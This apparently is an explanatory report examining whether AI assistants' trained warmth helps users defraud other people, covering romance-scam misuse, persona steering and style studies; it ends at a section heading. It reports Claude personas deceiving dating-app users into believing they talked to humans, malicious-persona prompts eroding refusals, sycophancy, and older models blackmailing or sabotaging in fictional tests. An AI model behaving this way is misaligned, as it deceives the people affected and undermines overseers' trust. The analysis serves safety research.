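# Whether an AI model's trained warmth and courtesy help its users deceive other people

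## What is being asked, and who are the parties?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Developers then train them to hold a helpful conversation, which generally includes being polite, encouraging and kind to the user. Users also have assistants write emails, letters and chat messages to other people. Most of these messages are innocent, but some are frauds. The question is whether the warmth and courtesy that developers train into an assistant for the user's benefit also help some users deceive the people they write to.

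A case from 2025 shows why somebody might suspect that a model's warmth helps its users deceive people. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a bot on the messaging service Telegram whose operators marketed it for romance scams (frauds in which the swindler feigns affection). The bot had over 10,000 monthly users and gave them access to several AI models, some of which made images for fake profiles. The operators advertised Claude for the written replies, calling it a "high EQ model" (one with high emotional intelligence).

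Anthropic was following a lead from an independent researcher who publishes as FrankonFraud. Users' requests were visible in the bot's Telegram channel, which had over 81,000 members, and FrankonFraud's *Super-AI* (2025) reproduces some of them. Users wanted translations, face swaps and a picture to show that they had been in hospital. They also asked the bot to compliment a person, or to answer a question "with high EQ". The operators charged nothing for the models, according to FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*.

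So the operators thought an emotionally attentive manner worth advertising, and at least some of their users wanted it. That is decent evidence of what people in the trade believe, but it doesn't show that the manner raised anybody's losses, because Anthropic gave no figures for losses and no comparison with scammers who used a blunter model or none. Anthropic did judge that the bot let non-native speakers write persuasive, emotionally intelligent messages without the usual linguistic red flags. But this judgement doesn't separate correct English from a warm tone, and a cold model could supply the correct English just as well. The users in FrankonFraud's examples also *asked* for compliments. A model that writes a compliment on request is following an instruction, so its behaviour is little evidence of the manner it would have adopted without one.

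### The developer, the user and the recipient

The question involves three parties. The developer trains the model to have a persona, meaning a stable character and way of speaking. The user asks the model for a "ghostwritten" text, meaning one that the user sends as their own. The recipient reads the text without having chosen to deal with an AI model, and usually without knowing that one was involved.

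Real cases are more complicated. The operators of the Telegram bot were intermediaries between Anthropic and the scammers, and many of the people who type messages in South-East Asian scam compounds are victims of trafficking. In this report, a user is anyone who gets the model to write to somebody else.

In 2020, before the current assistants existed, Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* defined its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. The paper distinguished this from people talking to a bot such as Siri, which represents nobody else. It also noted that the agent's autonomy can vary. The agent might only suggest replies for the sender to choose from, or it might conduct a conversation with minimal input.

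A newer case is at the far end of that range. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The model chatted with them directly, without a scammer copying out its replies. These people still count as recipients, because they believed they had matched with a human.

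This differs from the better-known problem of sycophancy, which involves only the developer and the user. A sycophantic model tends to tell its own user what the user would like to hear. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to answer more warmly and then asked them factual and medical questions. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and about 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In that experiment the user is the one misled, whereas a user who has a model ghostwrite a fraud knows about the deception. A developer could therefore eliminate a model's sycophancy and leave it just as capable of writing a charming letter for someone committing fraud.

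The same experiment also bears on fraud, because the warm models refused a standard set of harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Warmth training had therefore not made them noticeably more willing to help with wrongdoing. This suggests treating a model's willingness to help separately from how it writes once it agrees. Refusals also offer limited protection when a request looks ordinary. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude read like those of a normal role-play or companion service, and Anthropic found that Claude stayed in persona in effectively all of the exchanges it sampled.

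### How assistant training produces a manner

A base model has learned from text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. It has no settled manner because it continues any text in a matching style. Assistant training then turns it into a conversational helper. Developers have three main ways to instill a manner during this training, and they usually combine them.

The simplest method is to show the model example answers. In a passage Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes starting from a base model and training it on a broad set of ideal responses, including some written by people. Training makes answers like the examples more probable, and the model picks up their tone along with their substance. Tone can even be taught mostly on its own. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them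 less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took real conversations between people and AI models, rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained on the result. The dataset had 3,667 pairs of messages, which is very small for the field, and two passes through it produced most of the gain in warmth.

Developers also train models on preferences. People, or another AI model, judge which answers are better, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT trained partly with a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later withdrew the update because it was too flattering, and concluded that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, may have contributed to the problem. The ratings in such a system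 come from users, so someone who receives an email that ChatGPT drafted can't rate it.

Then there are written guidelines. OpenAI publishes a document it calls the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The default conversational style that OpenAI sets there is "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Companies do not disclose in full how they get from such a document to a trained model, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete procedure of their own:

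1. They wrote about ten statements in the first person describing a character, for example one that uses gentle teasing to keep an interaction friendly.
2. They gave the statements to a "teacher" model and had it answer a set of prompts in character. The model they wanted to train answered the same prompts without the statements. They then trained it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
3. They had the resulting model write about its own character and hold conversations with itself, and trained it further on 12,000 of these transcripts.

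They did this for 11 personas on each of three small models. When asked where to buy steroids, differently trained versions of one model all declined to help, but the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches and the sarcastic one made a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change in manner rather than content. They also ranked roughly 150 traits by how readily each model would express them. The three models' rankings agreed only moderately before training, with an average correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after they were trained towards the same personas. The persona largely overrode the differences between the starting models, which supports treating it as something a developer chooses.

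The choice also affects many people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged in 2025 that a single default personality served 500 million people a week.

### Four traits

"Manner" here means the way a text addresses its reader, as distinct from the information or requests it contains. Four traits come up repeatedly in the research, and this section separates them because they may have different effects. Each example below is a rewrite of the same plain sentence, "Send me your comments on the draft by Friday."

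| Trait | What it does | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Signals goodwill and friendliness towards the reader | "It was lovely to see you on Monday, and I can't wait to hear what you make of the draft by Friday." |
| Politeness | Softens the demand through conventional courtesy | "Could you please send me your comments on the draft by Friday? Thank you." |
| Reassurance | Lowers the reader's worry about complying | "Send me your comments on the draft by Friday. Rough notes are absolutely fine." |
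| Deference | Places the reader's judgement or standing above the writer's | "You know this subject far better than I do, so I'd be grateful for any comments you think worth making by Friday." |

This report follows Ibrahim and colleagues in defining warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent. They borrow the idea from social psychology, where warmth is a judgement about whether somebody means to help or harm. To measure it, they use a small language model to estimate how much more probable a text is after a phrase like "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". The method doesn't depend on who reads the text, so a researcher could apply it to a ghostwritten message as easily as to a chat reply.

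These traits overlap in practice. The warm training data in that study contained expressions of empathy and validating language, which are close to reassurance, so we cannot tell from the results which of these caused the effects. Reassurance is also hard to separate from a message's content because it is partly a claim about the world. "Rough notes are absolutely fine" is true in an honest message, but a fraudster who tells a victim that there is nothing to worry about is reassuring and lying in the same words. Politeness is much easier to add or remove without changing anything else, so experiments on it should be easier to interpret.

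### Three claims that must all be true

The worry about trained courtesy is really a chain of three claims.

**Carry-over** is the claim that the assistant's manner appears in ghostwritten text when nobody asked for it. The Telegram case cannot establish this, since the users whose requests we can see specified the tone they wanted. An early hint comes from a 2018 study by Hohenstein and Jung, cited by Hancock and colleagues, which found that the "smart replies" suggested by messaging software were overly positive ("sounds great!"). A writing tool can therefore introduce a tone that its user did not request. But those systems predate modern assistant training, so the study cannot show whether that training causes carry-over.

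**Effect on recipients.** Testing whether a warm, courteous manner makes people more likely to comply means holding the rest of the message fixed, including its grammar, its pretext and any personal details about the recipient. The answer may well depend on the type of fraud. A one-off email asking for a click gives tone little time to influence the recipient. Romance-baiting, in which fraudsters build a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment, gives it much more. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* compares AI agents with human operators in that setting. Too much courtesy might also make people suspicious.

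The **marginal effect** is the harm that the developer's choice of manner adds beyond what the same wrongdoer could have done without it. This is narrower than what companies usually try to estimate, which Anthropic calls "uplift" and defines as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without. A scammer may get a large uplift from translation and from holding many conversations at once, even if the model's pleasant manner contributes nothing. The right comparison is with the same scammer using a model that is neutral by default, who is free to ask that model for a friendlier tone or go elsewhere.

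Switching to another model looks fairly easy for scammers. In *Deceptive by Design*, written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates security threats, Di Girolamo (2026) examined software used in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program generated automated replies across 15 messaging and social media platforms. It connected directly to OpenAI's models and also to a service that lets operators switch between models from different developers, although encryption prevented him from seeing which others it called, if any. A companion program for monitoring workers connected to more than 20 models and providers, including Claude. But if every widely available assistant has much the same warm manner, a scammer who switches still gets that warmth, and whether it helps them deceive people may depend on the industry's common choice rather than any single company's.

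The three claims multiply, so the persona adds no victims if any one of them fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people receive a fraudulent message, and that 30 comply if its tone is neutral and 40 if it is courteous. Courtesy then accounts for ten victims. If the model writes neutrally unless told otherwise, its trained persona does not carry over into the message, and those ten result from the fraudster's instructions. If the model is courteous by default, but nine in ten fraudsters would have asked for courtesy had it been missing, the persona accounts for one victim. If 30 people complied with either tone, the persona would account for none, however much of its manner carried over and however hard courtesy was to get elsewhere.

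If the argument fails at any point, it no longer gives a developer a reason to change a model's personality, though the developer might have other reasons, such as sycophancy. How strong the reason must be to justify a change also depends on what users would lose. A developer who makes an assistant colder to frustrate fraudsters makes it colder for everyone else, including people who want help with a difficult letter to a friend. Whether to call the choice of a personality "dual use", the term for things made for good purposes that can also serve serious harm, depends on the size of the marginal effect as well as on its existence.

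## Why would a manner learned for helping users appear in text written for someone else?

Assistants learn their manner largely from conversations with users, so it isn't obvious that this manner would appear in a letter meant to be in the user's voice.

Two accounts of what assistant training changes are plausible. According to the *habit hypothesis*, it changes how the model writes in every voice. One network produces all of the model's text, so training that makes warm phrasing more probable in chat would also make it more probable in letters, stories and forum posts. According to the *role hypothesis*, the manner is part of one character, the assistant, and does not carry over when the model writes as somebody else.

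In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a theory behind the role hypothesis. A base model has to predict text by all sorts of people, so it learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Assistant training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this theory, the model is like an author and the Assistant is a character in its story. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

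The manner could still carry over under the role hypothesis. When a user requests a letter, the model might write as the user, but it might also keep writing as the Assistant, a courteous character drafting a letter for someone. The result would then reflect the Assistant's idea of a good letter. The two hypotheses differ mainly in what would remove the manner. Telling the model whose voice to use should leave much of the manner in place if it is a habit, whereas anything that takes the model out of the Assistant role should remove it if it belongs to that role.

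In the experiments below, models answered questions in character, wrote requests to other assistants, imitated social media users and played fictional villains. None of the experiments tested deceptive letters, so applying their results to fraud takes some inference.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the internal activity of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). As a language model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for a model playing a pirate lie consistently to one side of the points for the same model playing a lawyer, the direction from one group to the other separates pirates from lawyers.

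The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. Another model judged which answers expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the first model's activations over those answers. They also averaged its activations over its ordinary answers to the same questions. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary answers minus the average for all the roles that the model fully played.

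The researchers also looked for the direction that accounts for the most variation among the roles, without singling out the Assistant in advance, and found a similar one. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the model's ordinary voice lay almost at the consultants' end. So these models' characters seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

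Lu and colleagues tested what the direction does by "steering" the models, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. An unsteered model told to act as a debugger would still introduce itself as an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, it was more likely to give itself a human name and a career. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious persona. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same questions with no persona. The models' trained avoidance of harmful answers therefore largely disappeared when their role changed, which favours the role hypothesis. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to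 its persona.

Courtesy is distinct from harmlessness, though, and may survive a change of role for a different reason. The researchers also used the axis from assistant-trained models to steer the corresponding base models. Steering towards the Assistant made the base models complete sentences about themselves with more supportive occupations, such as therapist and consultant, and more agreeable traits, such as friendly and kind. Some of the Assistant's niceness therefore seems to come from the kinds of people who appear in ordinary text. A model that stops being the Assistant and writes as a nurse or a devoted friend can still draw on that text.

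A result from Qwen supports the same point. Its roles also varied along a direction separate from their likeness to the Assistant, with caregivers and counsellors at one end and hackers and spies at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively label these ends "empathetic" and "blunt". If warmth can vary separately from likeness to the Assistant, a model can leave the Assistant role without its text becoming colder.

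Whether ghostwriting takes a model out of the Assistant role seems to depend on the request. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas and tracked the model's position on the axis. The models stayed in the Assistant's range when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next answer well. Requests to edit or refine a text kept the model close to the Assistant, while requests for a specific authorial voice moved it away. So a model asked to tidy an email probably writes as the Assistant, and less so if the user describes a distinctive writer. However, Lu and colleagues didn't measure how courteous the drafts were.

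The Assistant Axis subtracts one average from another, which cancels whatever the two have in common. If training had made a model warmer in every voice, including a pirate's, the extra warmth would be in both averages and wouldn't appear in the difference. The method can therefore show that a behaviour belongs to a role, but it can't rule out a habit that carries across roles.

### The user role vector

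Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, which are models told to act as customers, students and so on. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* that these simulators are too cooperative and rarely get frustrated or give up. They cite earlier studies in which simulators wrote long, polite, explanatory messages even when told to speak as someone else. That is close to a direct report of the assistant's manner carrying over into another role, since a simulated user isn't supposed to sound like an assistant.

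Jeong and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's:

1. They sampled 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 types, such as programming and creative ideas.
2. They had the model write two reflections on each conversation, one from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic and wording should largely cancel out.
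3. They discarded reflections that a second model judged not to represent the assigned perspective.
4. They recorded the activations at the start of each reflection, subtracted the assistant's from the user's, and averaged the differences over all the conversations.

As a formula, the last step is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(h_\ell(d,\text{user}) - h_\ell(d,\text{asst})\right)$$

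where *D* is the set of conversations, |*D*| is their number, and *h* stands for the activations at layer *ℓ* for a reflection on conversation *d*. The result *v* is the user role vector. To steer the model, they rescaled the vector and added it to the activations at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The number *α* sets the strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the user's role, and a negative value pushes it towards the assistant's.

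They then had the model, Qwen 3.5 9B, write a request to an assistant for help with each of 100 everyday tasks, such as assembling flat-pack furniture. Another model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for likeness to real users' messages. The score combined brevity, informality and "information pacing", which is high when a message doesn't put all its details up front.

| Steering | Brevity | Informality | Information pacing | Mean |
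|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

In a second run, the score for steering towards the user was 3.42 instead of 3.76, while the other two scores barely changed. The direction of the effect is therefore clear, though its size is a little uncertain.

The middle row matters most for carry-over. The prompt asked the model to write a request but didn't tell it to sound like a user. By default the model wrote something almost as formal as the scale allows, much closer to the assistant extreme than to the user one. So the assistant's style did appear in a message a user would send. But a single direction, derived from a contrast between two roles, removed much of that style, as the role hypothesis predicts. These findings are compatible if the model stays in the assistant's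 role until something moves it out.

The scores don't measure warmth or courtesy, since a curt message and an affectionate one could both count as brief and informal. Jeong and colleagues came closer to measuring manner when they compared the user role vector with directions for 20 traits that they considered typical of assistants, including helpful, polite and sycophantic. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Most of the traits had negative similarity to the user vector, and "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" had the most negative values.

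However, the similarities were modest, and "deferential" and "patient" pointed towards the user instead. Jeong and colleagues think either party can show these two traits. That seems right, because people often defer to whoever is helping them. A deferential tone in a ghostwritten letter would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant's persona had carried over.

A good description of the sender changed the style far more than steering did. In a simulated maths lesson, the model played a struggling student, and a judge rated how similar its writing was to a real student's on a five-point scale. Steering raised the score from 2.10 to 2.33, while describing the real student's habits in the prompt raised it to 3.26. This favours the role hypothesis, although at 3.26 a fair amount of the style was still not the student's.

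The change of role may also fade. The model's activity along the user direction declined over conversations of 20 to 40 messages, whichever of four descriptions the prompt contained. Most of these results come from one fairly small model. Jeong and colleagues repeated some of the tests on two other models, where strong steering sometimes produced repeated words and meaningless text.

Like the Assistant Axis, the user role vector is calculated by subtracting one role from another, so it misses anything the two roles share. A better test of the habit hypothesis would be to have a base model and an assistant-trained model write in the same voice.

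### Base models and assistants imitating the same people

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, although they mainly wanted to know whether models can stand in for people in social science. Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating the style of real users. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the models' replies from human ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

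When the prompt described the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Base models were the hardest to detect. Better prompts narrowed the gap, but base models almost always remained the hardest, with the classifier roughly 75% to 85% accurate. Pagan and colleagues suggest that assistant training introduces stylistic regularities that make text more machine-like.

This is the best evidence here for the habit hypothesis, because the models had the same person to imitate and the assistant-trained ones still wrote in a way that made them detectable. But the evidence is thin. Only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were tested in both base and assistant-trained versions, and the two Mistral versions came from different releases. Eight of the nine models were small, and all nine are well behind current assistants.

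It is also unclear whether niceness gave the models away. Emotional tone was one of the most persistent differences between the models and people. Before any tuning, the categories that separated them included positive emotion, affection and optimism. A toxicity score was among the most useful features for nearly every model, and it remained useful after the researchers improved the prompts and fine-tuned the models. But a feature can help a classifier without showing whether the models were warmer than people or just different, so these results don't establish that trained politeness was the cause.

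Two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were also among the models with the most topical and emotional differences from human writing before tuning. After tuning, significant differences on X remained in only three models, including these two. So at least part of the emotional gap does not come from assistant training.

The changes that reduced detection also help in choosing between the hypotheses. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. A general description of the user's interests and way of communicating had almost no effect. The student profiles in Jeong and colleagues' experiment probably worked better because they described specific habits, such as spelling, punctuation and sentence length. Concrete information about how somebody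 writes seems to override a model's default style, but only partly. Studies of writing tools could show whether a user's own edits also override it.

### Playing villains and playing kind people

If assistant training leaves a habit of niceness, models should be bad at playing nasty characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* is an example of the top level, "moral paragons", and Joffrey Baratheon of *Game of Thrones* is one of the bottom level, "villains". Each model received a character profile and a scene, and continued the story in character. A judge model then listed every inconsistency with the profile and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

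$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *D*ₘ is the worst single rating, and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke, which compensates longer dialogues for having more room for mistakes.

The average score fell from 3.21 for the paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so selfishness seems to be a bigger obstacle than malice.

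Among villains, the negative traits with the highest average penalties were hypocrisy and deceitfulness, at 3.55 and 3.54. Yi and colleagues also single out manipulativeness, but manipulative villains averaged 3.39, slightly below the 3.41 average for negative traits overall. The ranking of traits is weak evidence, because these differences are small and each character has several traits at once. Villains described as *loyal* even had a higher average penalty than any of these groups, at 3.74, although there were only 23 of them.

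Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one of their examples, two schemers from a fantasy novel, Maeve and Erawan, meet outside a tower that Maeve wants to enter. In the original, she tries to seduce him. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 wrote calculated smiles and subtle provocations, which suited the characters much better.

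Yi and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training. That would favour the habit hypothesis, since a trained disposition would be persisting in another character's voice. But they tested no base models, and villains may be harder to write or harder for the judge to assess. They point out that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked much lower on villains than on general conversation. This suggests that safety training plays a role, but the models differ in many other ways.

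This benchmark gives little reassurance that models are bad at fraud, because it tests a different performance. The model has to play a schemer whose scheming is visible to the audience, and it loses points when the character isn't deceitful enough. A fraudulent letter should hide the scheming, so that the recipient sees only a considerate bank employee or an affectionate new friend. Models did best with kind characters. The dating-app studio's personas were also kind, and Claude played them reliably.

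A habit of niceness that makes a model's villains less convincing would therefore not weaken a fraudulent letter, because the letter can make false claims in gentle wording throughout. The model may still have difficulty with a long fraud when the kind character has to start steering the victim towards a payment, since it must then combine charm with a hidden purpose, as it did with Maeve. The benchmark gives some reason to expect clumsiness there, but we can't tell how much because its scenes are too different from a real fraud.

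### How far trained character spreads

Most research on whether models carry behaviour learned in one setting into others is about ethical conduct. A model's manner may not carry over in the same way, but these experiments are the closest evidence available.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which an AI agent could blackmail somebody or sabotage their work. Some older Claude models did so fairly often. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that training had consisted mostly of chat, whereas the tests had the model acting through software tools. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is a literal instance of the role hypothesis, since only the name had changed. Misbehaviour was still quite common under the name Claude, though, so the role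 explains only part of it.

The effects of other training spread much further. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced the model's own misbehaviour in tests as much as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled those tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The content of the examples also mattered. Training on examples in which the assistant merely behaved well reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to about 3%.

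To explain such differences, Marks and colleagues propose that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. They cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people. This broader effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

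The same reasoning could apply to courtesy. If a model is trained on letters that are warm even though users didn't ask for warmth, it may learn that the Assistant is warm towards everyone, but if users did ask, it may learn only that the Assistant follows instructions. This is speculation, but if it is right, whether courtesy carries over into text written for someone else would depend on fine details of the training data.

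Earlier training can also affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended character before the usual fine-tuning. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on which documents they had learned from.

Such documents don't always have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misbehaving AIs worsened its behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internal workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

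OpenAI's results are evidence against the idea that a model shows the same habit in every voice it writes in. They are weaker evidence against carry-over into letters, because drafting a message is an ordinary request for an assistant. One of the real chatbot conversations that Jeong and colleagues used was about congratulating a graduate. Developers' training conversations very probably include such requests, so a model could learn to write courteous letters directly rather than by extending its manner from chat.

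## How much of that manner remains in the message a user sends?

A model's manner can be lost at several steps before a message reaches its recipient. The user may ask for a particular style, the model writes a draft, and the user may edit it before sending. Researchers have measured each step, but in honest writing such as workplace emails, apologies and student essays rather than in fraud.

### The default draft

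The closest evidence on default drafts comes from *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had people and language models play a game as a human resources officer who must resolve awkward situations by email. In one situation, a valued new employee wants a private office that company rules don't allow him, and the player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. Another model rated over 600 emails from 1 to 7 for formality and for empathy, meaning how far an email tried to understand the recipient's concern and help with it. The models' emails mostly scored high on both. People's emails varied far more, and some were curt and dismissive.

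These situations call for tact, so some of the models' empathy is a response to the task. But people given the same tasks wrote less empathetically on the whole. Part of the gap may be due to some human players showing their annoyance after failing repeatedly.

How polite a draft is also depends on the model. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had three models draft emails to a boss for an experiment described below. They counted markers of politeness and indirectness, such as apologies, thanks and hedges. When prompted in English, GPT-5.5 used 6.6 markers per 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.7. Claude therefore used about a third more markers than GPT-5.5, although each average comes from only nine drafts. The language of the prompt made a similar difference. Across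 the three models, Japanese prompts produced 10.5 markers per 100 words and English ones 7.8.

Linguists distinguish "positive" politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and expressions of interest, from "negative" politeness, which reduces the imposition on the reader through hedging and indirectness. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), models rely disproportionately on negative politeness, even in contexts where people prefer to build rapport. A model's default courtesy may therefore be more careful than affectionate.

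A tougher test of the default manner is to request text in which cheerfulness would be out of place. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, had six models write tweets in English that conveyed emotions such as anger, fear and sadness. A program that counts words in psychological categories then scored each text's tone on a scale up to about 100, where a high score means positive language. These are some of the results for negative emotions:

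| Emotion requested | Tone of human texts | Tone of models' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1 | GPT-4o 93, DeepSeek 94 |
| Sadness | 1 | DeepSeek 96, Jais 3 |
| Fear | 1 | GPT-4o 31, Gemini 39 |
| Disgust | 17 | Gemini 1, Mistral 1 |

The anger scores could come from the models' habitual pleasantness or from the prompt, which forbade them to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. The human texts came from existing collections and had no such restriction. A model that can't write "furious" may resort to sarcasm, and a program that counts words could count a sarcastic "great" as positive. The models also weren't more positive than people for every emotion. Jais, a model developed for Arabic, nearly matched people on sadness, and two models were more negative than people when expressing disgust. Alsadhan published only some of the scores, mainly those that were clearly far from the human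 scores or close to them, so we can't calculate how positive the models were on average.

The same study has better evidence that models express emotion in a style of their own. A classifier trained to recognise emotions in human texts scored 0.77 out of 1 on other human texts, but only 0.18 on the models' tweets. A classifier trained on the models' tweets scored 0.77 on other tweets by the models. The models' emotional cues were therefore consistent, but different from people's. In Arabic, Alsadhan tested personality traits instead of emotions and did not measure tone, so the study can't show whether a positive tone persists across languages. Alsadhan collected the tweets between December 2024 and March 2025, so the models are well behind current ones.

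### Formality and warmth can move in opposite directions

Many users write a message and then ask a model to improve it. This is easier to study than a model drafting from scratch, because researchers can compare the result with the user's original to see what the model changed.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of use in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They first had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Compared with essays by people without a model, essays by those who relied heavily on it had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The researchers then had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models reduced pronouns by 40% to 60%, while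 the students made very small grammatical changes.

The essays became both more distant and more emotional. They lost half of their pronouns, which makes a text more formal and impersonal, but the models also used 37% to 54% more positive words, 17% to 53% more words associated with trust, and 24% to 38% more negative words. Overall, the emotional language tilted moderately towards the positive. "The assistant's manner" is therefore several features that can change separately, and a researcher who measures only one could conclude that models make writing warmer or colder, depending on the feature.

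Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this combination may arise because training on people's ratings favours text that persuades as many readers as possible, through feeling as well as argument. That is plausible, but they didn't compare assistants with base models, so they can't show that assistant training is responsible.

Newer models have a similar effect on more personal writing. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 true stories that people had told about their own lives. On average, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while emotion words rose by 14%. Each of the 13 style features he measured changed in the same direction with all three models. The models come from different companies, so this supports the suspicion that a scammer who switches assistants gets much the same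 manner. But the size of the change varied a lot, averaging 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini.

Emotion words are an imperfect measure of warmth because they include words for unpleasant feelings. *CLEAR* (2025), in which Llama 3.1 rewrote several collections of arguments, gives a reason to doubt that rewriting makes text more positive in general. By the paper's measure of sentiment, 335 texts became clearly more negative, 211 clearly more positive, and 203 stayed about the same. Overall, the texts drifted towards a neutral tone.

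Models may remove hostility more reliably than they add affection, which would reconcile these findings. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, gave four small open models a request that a real user might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." They then tested how well trained classifiers, standing in for readers, could still rank the messages by qualities such as rudeness and empathy.

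Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% of the words. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, and the rudest fifth of requests scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on the classifier's measure of politeness than before. The classifiers kept only 42% of their ability to rank messages by toxicity and 67% for politeness, but 95% for empathy. Rewording alone doesn't have this effect. When Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, 21% of the words changed, but the classifiers kept at least 89% of their ability on every social quality.

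However, if a model made every message equally warmer, their ranking would stay the same, so the result for empathy doesn't rule out a general increase in warmth. The effect depends on how much a model rewrites. Qwen3 14B changed only 10% of the words and preserved at least 94% of each social signal.

Removing rudeness matters to a fraudster mainly if their own draft is brusque or impatient. Someone who asks a model to polish a demanding message may get back a civil one without having mentioned courtesy. Whether it would also be friendly is much less certain.

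### When the user asks for another style

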